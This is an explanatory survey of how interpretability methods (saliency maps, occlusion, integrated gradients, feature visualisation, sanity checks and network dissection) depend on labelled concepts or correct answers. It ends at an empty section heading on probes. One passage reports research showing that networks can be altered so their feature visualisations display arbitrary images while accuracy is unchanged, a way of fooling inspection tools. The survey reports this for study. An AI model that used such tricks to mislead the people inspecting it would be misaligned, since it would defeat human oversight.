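# Ground-truth dependence of interpretability methods: which need labelled concepts or correct answers, and what happens when people cannot judge the output

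## What ground truth means for an interpretability method

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network represents and why it produces its outputs. This research is needed because programmers write the procedure by which a network learns, but not the computation it ends up performing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "interpretability method" for any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms a person can understand.

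Interpretability methods produce claims that can be wrong. Ground truth means the facts someone checks those claims against. For example, tomorrow's weather is the ground truth for today's forecast. In interpretability, it is much less obvious what those facts are, who has them, and at what point a method needs them.

### Networks, units and policies

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". The network computes the output in successive steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to each sum. The numbers that the layers produce for a given input are called activations. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs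 fit the training data better. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still change with each input.

A unit is either a neuron, which is one of the numbers a network computes, or a channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in an image. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" more broadly for any single number that a network computes from its input, including a weighted sum of many neurons. Researchers call such a sum a direction, and many methods look for directions because a concept may not correspond to a single neuron.

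Some networks choose actions instead of naming objects. A network that plays a video game takes the screen as input and outputs a move, and its rule for choosing actions in each situation is its policy. Training usually changes the policy to increase the total reward, where a reward is a number the game returns when something good or bad happens. Unlike a photograph of a cat, a moment in a game often doesn't come with a right answer, and for most interesting games nobody knows the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected total reward.

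### Correct, plausible, and true of the model

Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs in which most cats sit on grass and most dogs lie on carpets. It learns to rely on the grass, so it correctly labels a new picture of a cat on a lawn, but it would also call a dog on the same lawn a cat. An interpretability method wrongly attributes the "cat" output to the animal's ears. Most people would accept this explanation because they would use the ears themselves.

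For a photograph of a cat on grass, "cat" is the correct answer, meaning the right output for the task. Marks on the photograph that say "ears here" and "grass here" are concept labels, which record that a concept is present in an input or in some part of it. Both marks are accurate, but no amount of labelling will show which of the two concepts the network uses. The network's decision depends on the grass, which is a fact about the model's computation. An experiment can establish this, for instance by pasting the same cat onto a carpet and checking how the score changes.

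The mistake also occurs in practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that recognised a fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding it.

Researchers call an explanation plausible when it makes sense to people and faithful when it matches what the model computes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that produced the output. For example, if a cat classifier relies on the grass in the background, "it uses the ears" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) applies the same distinction to ground truth, which can mean either the features that make something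 a cat or the features that affect the model's prediction, even irrelevant ones. The paper adopts the second meaning, as do most people who test explanation methods. By that standard, a method that identifies the grass has succeeded, because the classifier does rely on it, even though a good classifier wouldn't.

Correct answers cannot stand in for facts about the computation, because very different mechanisms can give the same outputs. A network that recognises cats by their ears and one that relies on grass give the same answer for every photograph of a cat on grass. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that examining a model's internals does not automatically identify the mechanism either. Its example is a hypothetical translation model trained on sentences in which all the doctors are men and no other men appear. One neuron makes the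 model choose the Spanish masculine article "el". The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, which would mean there is no such bias. Both descriptions fit every training sentence equally well. Only sentences from outside the training data, about a female doctor or a male nurse, could distinguish them.

Facts about the computation include both what a network represents and what it uses, and a network can represent something it does not use. The grass classifier's activations might well reveal whether ears are present, although its decision ignores them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people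 actually categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. So a method can correctly identify a concept in a network without showing whether the network uses it.

### To run, to read and to test

A method may need ground truth to run, or people may need it to understand the method's output or to check whether that output is right. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering in a roughly similar way: decomposing a network into parts, describing the parts and validating the descriptions.

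Methods differ most visibly in what they need to run. Training a small classifier to read "ears" from the activations requires someone to collect pictures and mark which ones contain ears. Nobody has to mark anything to cover patches of a picture one after another and record how far the cat score falls. People usually say that a method of this second sort "needs no labels", which is accurate about running it.

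A person still has to look at the result, which may be a heat map over the photograph or a set of images that strongly activate some unit, and name what it shows. The reader therefore supplies the concept that the method did without. Räuker and colleagues regard this as the weakest form of evidence, because someone who looks at a visualisation, says "this looks like X" and concludes that the neuron detects X has mistaken a hypothesis for a conclusion. It also works only if the reader already has the concept, as everyone does with an ear.

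Testing a description of a feature usually requires concept labels, even when a label-free method discovered the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies that score explanations of units and found that nearly all of them compare how active the unit was on each input with whether the proposed concept was present in that input. Those judgments of whether the concept is present are the labels, and they may come from an annotated dataset, paid raters, another model, or the prompts used to generate images.

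A test that uses labels can still be unsound, as an example from the same paper shows. The example has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active on the first three, so the right description is "pet". One common score is the share of strongly activating pictures that contain the concept, but "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. Another is the share of pictures with the concept that activate the neuron, but "pet" and "dog" both get a perfect score. Dividing the number of pictures that have both the concept and the activation by the number that have either gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", which is the desired ranking. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks, one that deletes half of the concept labels at random and one that adds spurious labels. They reasoned that a decent score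 should drop in both cases. Only 5 of the 18 scores they examined passed. The very common practice of showing raters only the inputs that activate a unit most failed. Even a score that passes only establishes when a unit is active, not whether the network uses that activity.

### An answer key that nobody can read

Ground truth can be missing even when researchers can inspect every number in a network. Jessica Rumbelow, an interpretability researcher, explains why in a forum post, *The Ground Truth Problem*. The architecture and weights fully specify what a model does, but a person cannot read them. The
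description "This model classifies cats" is easy to read but gives almost no information. A useful explanation has to be more readable than the weights and more informative than that description, and no such explanation exists in advance for comparison.

Rumbelow gives the example of two methods applied to a cat classifier. One reports that the model uses ears and whiskers, and the other that it uses eyes and tails. Sanity checks can eliminate plainly broken methods, but when two methods pass and disagree, they cannot show which is closer to the truth. People often choose the explanation that looks more sensible. Rumbelow thinks this is a very bad habit, and in the grass case it would favour the wrong method.

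When there is no answer key, an interpretability method can be compared with published expert analyses, but these seem best understood as good hypotheses about the computation, which themselves need checking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, that explains the roles of components inside other language models. Its explanations seemed competitive with those of human researchers on six tasks from the literature, but on closer inspection some of the disagreements cast doubt on the human explanations. Earlier researchers had named one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it draws information from the word or word fragment just before the current one. In 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The name may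 fit better on the narrow task for which those researchers chose it, though the agent's own experiments had not shown a consistent pattern either. Some of the agreement was also suspect, because Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses.

The other substitute is a numerical score for faithfulness. A typical score is computed by keeping the components that an explanation names, disturbing the rest of the network, and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested such scores on sets of components that human researchers had identified and on benchmark networks with known mechanisms. They made edited versions of equal size and found that a version can score higher even though it reproduces the model's behaviour less well. They attribute this to the disturbance changing the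 conditions under which the chosen components operate, so that the score partly measures how compatible the components are with the disturbance.

### A model that only adds

Rumbelow suggested a way around the problem, which is to test methods on a model so simple that everybody understands it completely. The simplest is a sum:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = x₁ + … + xₙ

If the inputs are 3, 5 and 2, the output is 10 and the contributions are 3, 5 and 2. A saliency map, a picture of how much each part of an input matters to a chosen output, should therefore be identical to the input. Any difference between the two shows exactly where the method has made an error.

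Setting each input to zero in turn lowers the output by 3, 5 and 2, so a method that removes inputs recovers their contributions exactly. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, is 1 for all three inputs, so it rates them equally. That is correct as a measure of sensitivity but not of contribution. Even for a model this transparent, the ground truth depends on what it means for an input to "matter".

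Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran a much richer version of the test on 2,000 generated formulas. Each formula added up separate terms, some of which combined several inputs, so the exact contribution of every term was known. They applied five popular explanation methods that also split an output into a sum. All five became less accurate as the number of inputs grew and as the terms combined more of them. On models fitted to real data, SHAP had errors of at most 0.003 on three tabular datasets and 0.049 on small images of handwritten digits, where 0 is perfect. LIME's errors ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. Methods whose contributions added up to nearly the right output did not reliably divide it correctly among the terms. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that does poorly on these models should not be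 expected to do well on ordinary networks, where inputs interact far more.

A method that succeeds on toy models may still fail on real ones. One reply to Rumbelow's post objected that nobody knows how well such success carries over, since real models are certainly more complex and might be complex in a different way. The results of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues partly support this objection. In their simplest task, a network with three inputs learned whether a weighted sum of sine curves exceeded a threshold. The plain gradient agreed almost perfectly with the known importances, scoring 0.980, where 1 is perfect. Another task used silhouettes of artificial birds, and they defined the true importance of a beak or a wing as the change in the network's output when someone removes it. The gradient scored 0.378 on this task, and no method scored above 0.380. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated,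 because in the three-input task they defined importance as the effect of lowering an input by one hundredth of its range, which is very nearly what a gradient measures. They present synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications. Researchers have since built more realistic models with a deliberately planted property to look for, which narrows the gap between toy and real models but doesn't close it.

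The commenter who doubted toy models also argued that saying some activations represent a car means matching them against a notion of what a car is. Toy problems have clear answers because people already have exact definitions of everything in them, such as addition. Another commenter proposed that interpretability should identify the assumptions a model depends on for its correct results. If a classifier relies on the assumption that something is a cat exactly when it has cat ears and whiskers, people can look for cases where this fails, such as a cat whose ears are out of view. But judging whether such an assumption holds takes a good understanding of the world, in addition to any understanding of the network.

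People have that understanding of cats. They can label the ears, confirm the answer, recognise grass in a heat map and think of testing the model on a photo of a dog on a lawn. Barez and colleagues note that a model trained on chess or Go may settle on solutions that its developers did not or could not anticipate. Each of these steps is then in doubt, because perhaps nobody knows the best move, and there may be no word for the idea behind it. In that case, the facts about the computation are still in the weights, but the people studying them have neither answers nor labels. How much of each interpretability method still works then depends on which of its stages relied on human judgement.

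## Saliency, occlusion and feature visualisation: methods that run without labels (from 2013)

In 2013, researchers studying what image classifiers had learned had more than a million labelled photographs available, but the methods they introduced that year do not use labels after training. A person supplies a network, an output to explain and, in most cases, an input, and gets back a picture. The labels have already shaped the network during training, and checking whether the picture is right requires labels again, or some substitute for them.

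### The gradient of a chosen output

Suppose a classifier's score for a class were simply a weighted sum of the pixels. The size of each weight would then show how much its pixel counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. A deep network does not compute a weighted sum, but very close to one particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score S_c with respect to the pixels:

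w = ∂S_c / ∂I, taken at I = I₀

To make a saliency map, researchers run an image through the network, pick one class score and use backpropagation to calculate how that score depends on each pixel value. In training, backpropagation calculates how the error depends on each weight, but here the weights stay fixed. A pixel in a colour photograph has three values, so it has three derivatives. Only the largest is kept, ignoring sign, which leaves one number per pixel. The whole map takes a single backward pass.

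To make a saliency map, a person only has to choose which output to explain. Simonyan and colleagues chose the class with the highest score, whether or not it was correct. Their network's highest-scoring class was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. The calculation is the same either way, and the map of a mistake may be more useful because it may point to what contributed to the error.

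### Covering part of the picture

A derivative only describes the effect of very small changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested large changes by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the network's outputs at each position. They plotted the probability of the correct class, but the label only determined which output to plot, and any other output would have worked. They also recorded the most probable class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable class became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

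In their other examples, what the network represents differs from what it uses. For each photograph, they also tracked the channel that responded most strongly in the last convolutional layer. For a car, this channel responded to text on the bodywork, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. For a picture of several people and a dog, the channel responded to the faces, but the output depended on the dog.

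Occlusion requires someone to choose the size of the square and what to fill it with. A network may well react to a grey square itself, not just to the loss of what it covers. Later perturbation methods make these choices differently. RISE covers the image with random masks, while LIME hides patches in many combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used 600 masks per image for RISE and 1,500 altered copies for LIME. In genomics, researchers change one letter of a DNA sequence at a time. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that every such change requires another run of the network, and that the results can understate an input's importance once the output has reached its ceiling.

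### Gradients added up from a baseline

Gradients also miss an input's effect when the output has reached its ceiling. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

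Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline: an input x′ that stands for the absence of whatever the network might respond to, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, computes the gradient at each step, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

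In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. The resulting numbers always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

Choosing a baseline requires some knowledge of the subject, though not a correct answer. The formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline a perfectly black pixel always scores zero. A black cat's fur would score zero however much the network relied on it. Shrikumar and colleagues, whose method also compares an input with a reference, recommend using domain knowledge to choose the reference and sometimes using several. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled versions of the sequence.

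### One known function, several kinds of importance

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the ceiling problem with a tiny network that adds two inputs and caps the result at 1, so f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂). At the point (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the output is 1.

A slight change in either input leaves the sum far above the cap, so the gradient is 0 for both. Occlusion also gives 0 for both, because setting either input to zero leaves a sum of 1 and the output doesn't change. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) follow the points (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each input is 1 over the first half of this path and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. Each input moves a distance of 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

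Sundararajan and colleagues widen the disagreement with a second function, which returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3. They compare integrated gradients with Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP methods. Shapley values are computed by switching the inputs from the baseline to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each input's effect.

| Method | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
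|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Occluding one input at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

No two rows are the same, and every number in them is correct. We know both functions completely, so no further fact about them could settle which row shows the real importance. The gradient measures the effect of a slight change, and occlusion measures the effect of removing one input while keeping the other. The last two methods divide up the total rise from the baseline by different rules, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one division to the other seems somewhat subjective. Even a single method can give different answers depending on the baseline. With (1, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients give 0 and 0 for the capped sum, because the output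 is already at its ceiling.

In the capped sum, either input is enough on its own, so removing just one changes nothing and both inputs score zero. A cat classifier that needs ears or whiskers would behave the same way on a photograph that shows both. Covering only the ears or only the whiskers would not change its output, but covering both would make it miss the cat. The zeros are easy to misread as evidence that the classifier uses neither feature.

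### Images made to excite a unit

Saliency maps concern one input at a time. Feature visualisation is an attempt to show what a unit or a class responds to in general. It uses the same derivatives, but instead of displaying them it follows them. The procedure starts from a blank or random image, computes how each pixel affects the target, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the target, and repeats. Simonyan and colleagues searched in this way for the image I that maximises

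S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term is a penalty on large pixel values and λ sets its strength. *Feature Visualization* (2017) lists other possible targets, including a neuron at one position, a whole channel and a whole layer.

The search requires no photographs, labelled or unlabelled, but naming its target can require labels. In a classifier trained with labels, it is already known which output is "cat". Simonyan and colleagues mention earlier researchers who visualised a network trained without labels and needed a separate set of annotated images to find out which neuron corresponded to which class.

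A person also has to restrict the search, because an unrestricted search produces an image full of fine noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing. Common remedies are to blur the image between steps, shift or rotate it slightly so that only robust patterns survive, or add a second model of what real photographs look like. The second model gives the most realistic pictures, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the added model.

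Feature visualisations can be easy to misread. One neuron's visualisation in *Feature Visualization* showed eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, a combination that no single word describes. People can also skip the search and find the photographs in a collection that activate a unit most. Zeiler and Fergus did this for a channel whose strongest image patches seemed to have little in common. They then projected the activations back onto the pixels, which showed that the channel responded to grass in the background.

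### Boxes, deleted pixels and axioms

Researchers can check a saliency map against boxes that people have drawn around the objects. Simonyan and colleagues converted their maps into boxes for an ImageNet competition in locating objects and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, who had trained on that task. This is a fair test of finding objects, but as a test of explanation it measures agreement with people and penalises a correct map whenever the network relies on something outside the box. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also highlights the leaf, which may well have contributed to the prediction.

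Asking people directly has the same limitation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports a survey in which 148 people chose the best maps of animal photographs without knowing which method had made them. ProtoPNet, a network that compares images with learned prototypes, received 1,045 points and RISE 643. In some cases the choices correlated strongly with features that respondents had named as important, such as an elephant's trunk or a zebra's stripes. The survey measured which maps people found plausible, and respondents had no way to tell which were faithful.

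Deleting pixels instead checks a saliency map against the model. If the map is right, disturbing the pixels it ranks highest should lower the model's score a lot. But a photograph with scrambled patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall just because the image is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would show whether a bad result came from the altered image, a badly behaved model or a bad explanation method.

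They turned to axioms for this reason. One, sensitivity, requires that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets some credit. Another, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical explanations. Gradients fail the first, and several popular methods fail the second. Integrated gradients satisfy both, as do other methods, including Shapley values. The axioms therefore rule out some methods but don't determine which of the last two rows of the table to use. A method that satisfies implementation invariance also can't reveal when two networks compute the same function by different internal steps.

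### Two randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised tests of saliency methods that don't require correct answers. They first warned that an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no neural network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. People find outlines meaningful, so a method that merely traces them will look convincing.

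In their first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the old. In a variant, they randomised each layer separately and left the others as trained. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. A map that depends on the relation between images and labels should differ between this network and a normal one.

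Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which combines the channels of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps barely changed, no matter how much of the network was randomised. People were using such maps to debug models, but a map that doesn't depend on the model cannot help with that.

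Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The maps' rank correlation with the originals stayed high when signs were ignored, but dropped to zero almost immediately when signs were included. A person looking at the map could therefore miss damage that a computer could detect easily. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so even with random gradients the map keeps some of the picture's shape, especially for a handwritten digit on an empty background.

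Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network, not that the map is right. For example, a pattern of dots generated from the weights would change completely when the weights did, but it would explain nothing. The plain gradient passes both tests and still gives 0 for both inputs of the capped sum. Adebayo and colleagues present their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

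Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the first test depends on the data. It uses tasks in which each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks, as the plain gradient did, and highlighted the object that mattered. Its maps can therefore depend on what a network has learned, at least where the task forces a choice between objects. These tasks also give a good idea of where the map should point, whereas the paper notes that nobody knows the correct map for ordinary images.

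### From a picture to a claim

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, think the underlying problem is that people rarely turn these pictures into claims that could be wrong. They give the example of "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function", which no result could refute. A stronger version predicts that silencing curve-selective neurons will reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and includes a rival theory that predicts otherwise. Similarly, a claim based on a saliency map, such as "the network uses the ears", becomes testable once someone predicts that covering the ears will lower the score more than covering an equal area elsewhere. The capped sum shows that even this test can fail when the whiskers alone are enough.

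Leavitt and Morcos also cite evidence that saliency maps help people less than one would expect. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found in 2017 that the maps did not improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about images, and Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a weak improvement in 2020. Visualisations of single units can also mislead. They repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random static. The search for its ideal input may end at a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice.

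Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether this sort of mismatch is common. They first showed that it is possible by altering networks so that the visualisations of their units displayed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on real photographs hardly changed. Their more important test used ordinary networks, since few people would alter a network this way if they wanted to understand it. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They took the similarity between photographs of the same class as the highest a visualisation could be expected to reach, and found that the network processes visualisations largely along different paths from natural images.

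That check needs photographs sorted by class, so it depends on labels even though the method itself does not. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualisation can come with a guarantee only if people already know a good deal about the network's structure. They still consider it useful for looking at individual parts of a network. Their results seem to justify treating each visualisation as a source of hypotheses, as happened with the dog-fur neuron.

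Saliency maps can be useful in the same role. Stefanowski describes classifiers of face photographs that consistently judged people wearing neckties not to be smiling. Saliency maps helped to expose this reliance on neckties, and most of the methods the researchers then used to remove the concept from the networks improved standard measures of fairness. The maps helped the researchers decide what to look for, but confirming the problem and its repair required people who could recognise a necktie and records of who was smiling.

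### Which truth, and which measure of faithfulness

The benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues uses artificial birds instead of natural images. Its training set includes birds with parts missing, so removing a wing later does not give the network an unfamiliar input. Some earlier synthetic benchmarks took the true importances from the formula that generated the labels, so those importances describe the data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take theirs from the trained network, so they are defined even when the network is wrong. One of their classifiers, which took the birds' outlines as a series of distances, recognised only about 63% of its examples, but its importances were just as well defined for the ones it got wrong.

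The result still depends on the measure used to compare a map with this truth. On the bird silhouettes, LIME located the bird well but divided the credit poorly among its parts. It came last of six methods on a measure of overlap, with 0.293 out of 1, but first on a measure of how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant regions, with 0.932. The plain gradient scored 0.500 on the second measure, the same as a random map.

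The ground truth for the birds also matches only the occlusion row in the table of methods. For the capped sum, it would be 0 and 0, so integrated gradients' answer would count as an error. A similar mismatch probably partly explains why integrated gradients scored only 0.642 on the task with three numerical inputs. The small steps in that task favoured the plain gradient, while integrated gradients measure the whole rise from zero.

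*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that three established criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In its example, a model with four inputs scores 20 when all of them are switched on. Switching off one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importances to the inputs. The first criterion, infidelity, is the average squared gap between an explanation's importances and the actual drops. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the two top-ranked inputs stay on, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only those two are switched off.

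| Importances | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion favours a different explanation. The explanation in the first row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one input, yet the two inputs it ranks as most important keep only 1 of the 20 points when all the others are removed. The example is constructed, so it shows that such reversals can occur, but not how often they do in real models.

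Shanklin and colleagues argue that the three criteria measure different things, so none is a faulty version of another. A list of importances can mean that removing an input has a certain effect, that some inputs are enough to support the output, or that the output depends on them. "Faithful" only requires the claim to be accurate, whichever of these it is. All three criteria use only the model's own scores, so researchers could compute them for a system whose answers nobody can check, but they would need a reason from outside the model to choose between them.

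In their case study, such a reason could come from the law. In the United States, a creditor who turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the input features, and reports the largest shares. The law has at least two purposes: to discourage discrimination, which requires disclosing the actual grounds for the decision, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve or correct an error. Shanklin and colleagues judge the procedure by these purposes and by the rules for what a notice must contain. They conclude that these standards justify some of the procedure's choices and leave others open.

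## Network dissection, concept vectors and probes: methods that need labelled concepts (from 2017)

Studying a network through feature visualisations requires a person to look at each unit and think of a name for it. This is slow for a network with thousands of units, and two people may choose different names. In 2017, researchers began to replace this step with collections of examples in which people had already labelled the concepts. A computer can then name each unit and score each name, but the result depends on which concepts the collection covers and who labelled them.

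### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) score each channel of an image network on how well it outlines a concept. They first merged five existing image collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most objects and parts, people had marked the exact pixels. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

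To dissect a unit k, they run every image through the network and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. A channel's grid of activations is much coarser than the photograph, so they enlarge it to the photograph's size by interpolation. The regions above the threshold form a mask M_k. For each concept c, the labels provide a second mask L_c, and the score is the area the two masks share divided by the area that either covers:

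IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

The sums in the intersection over union (IoU) run over all images with labels for that category of concept. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that score exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 200 pixels, the concept "cat" covers 1,000, and they overlap in 100. The union is 200 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,100 pixels, so the score is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. That is more than twice the cut-off, so the unit counts as a cat detector even though it misses 90% of the cat pixels and half of its mask lies on something else. The cut-off has to be so low partly because the strict activation threshold makes the masks small. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 10%, the score cannot exceed 0.05, even when the mask lies entirely inside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number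 of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

### Checking the names and rotating the units

Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, to recognise places, then asked people to judge the names that network dissection gave its units. The raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. At the last convolutional layer, the raters judged 71% of the method's names descriptive, against 91% of names that other people had written. At the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages leave out units for which people had found no valid description, about a quarter of the last layer and two fifths of the first.

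*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that raters accepted 86% of the method's scene names at the last layer but only 39% of its texture names. In some disagreements, neither name looks wrong. For example, the method named one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

This human check is a weaker test than the score it was meant to check, intersection over union. Raters saw only the images that activated a unit most. Using only those images failed one of the two sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues, while intersection over union passed both.

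Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. They used a rotation to replace the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation can be exactly undone, so a network that undoes it in its next step gives the same outputs as before. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the upper layers on rotated activations and reached an accuracy of 51.7%, against 51.9% without the rotation. So one cannot tell from a network's accuracy how many of its units match human concepts. Network dissection can also distinguish two networks that compute the same function, which no attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance can do.

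### What is on the list

Bau and colleagues point out that a unit scores as uninterpretable if it responds to a concept missing from Broden. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit matches no human concept or that it matches one nobody labelled, which makes some comparisons hard to interpret. For instance, networks trained without labels, such as those that learned by adding colour to black-and-white photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the weaker training signal. Another possible explanation is that some of these networks' units respond to concepts missing from Broden.

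The name a unit receives can depend on the dataset, even when the concepts are on the list. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) dissected one network twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, which are both parts of Broden. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names. One was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal. These units usually scored below 0.04 for the name from the other dataset, which suggests that most were not responding to both concepts. In a related experiment, they explained the network's outputs as weighted sums of the concepts present. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, and plaything and road with the other.

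The network was the same each time, so the differences must come from the labelled images. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is the mix of subjects. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but concede that very few large labelled datasets exist.

### Probes and their controls

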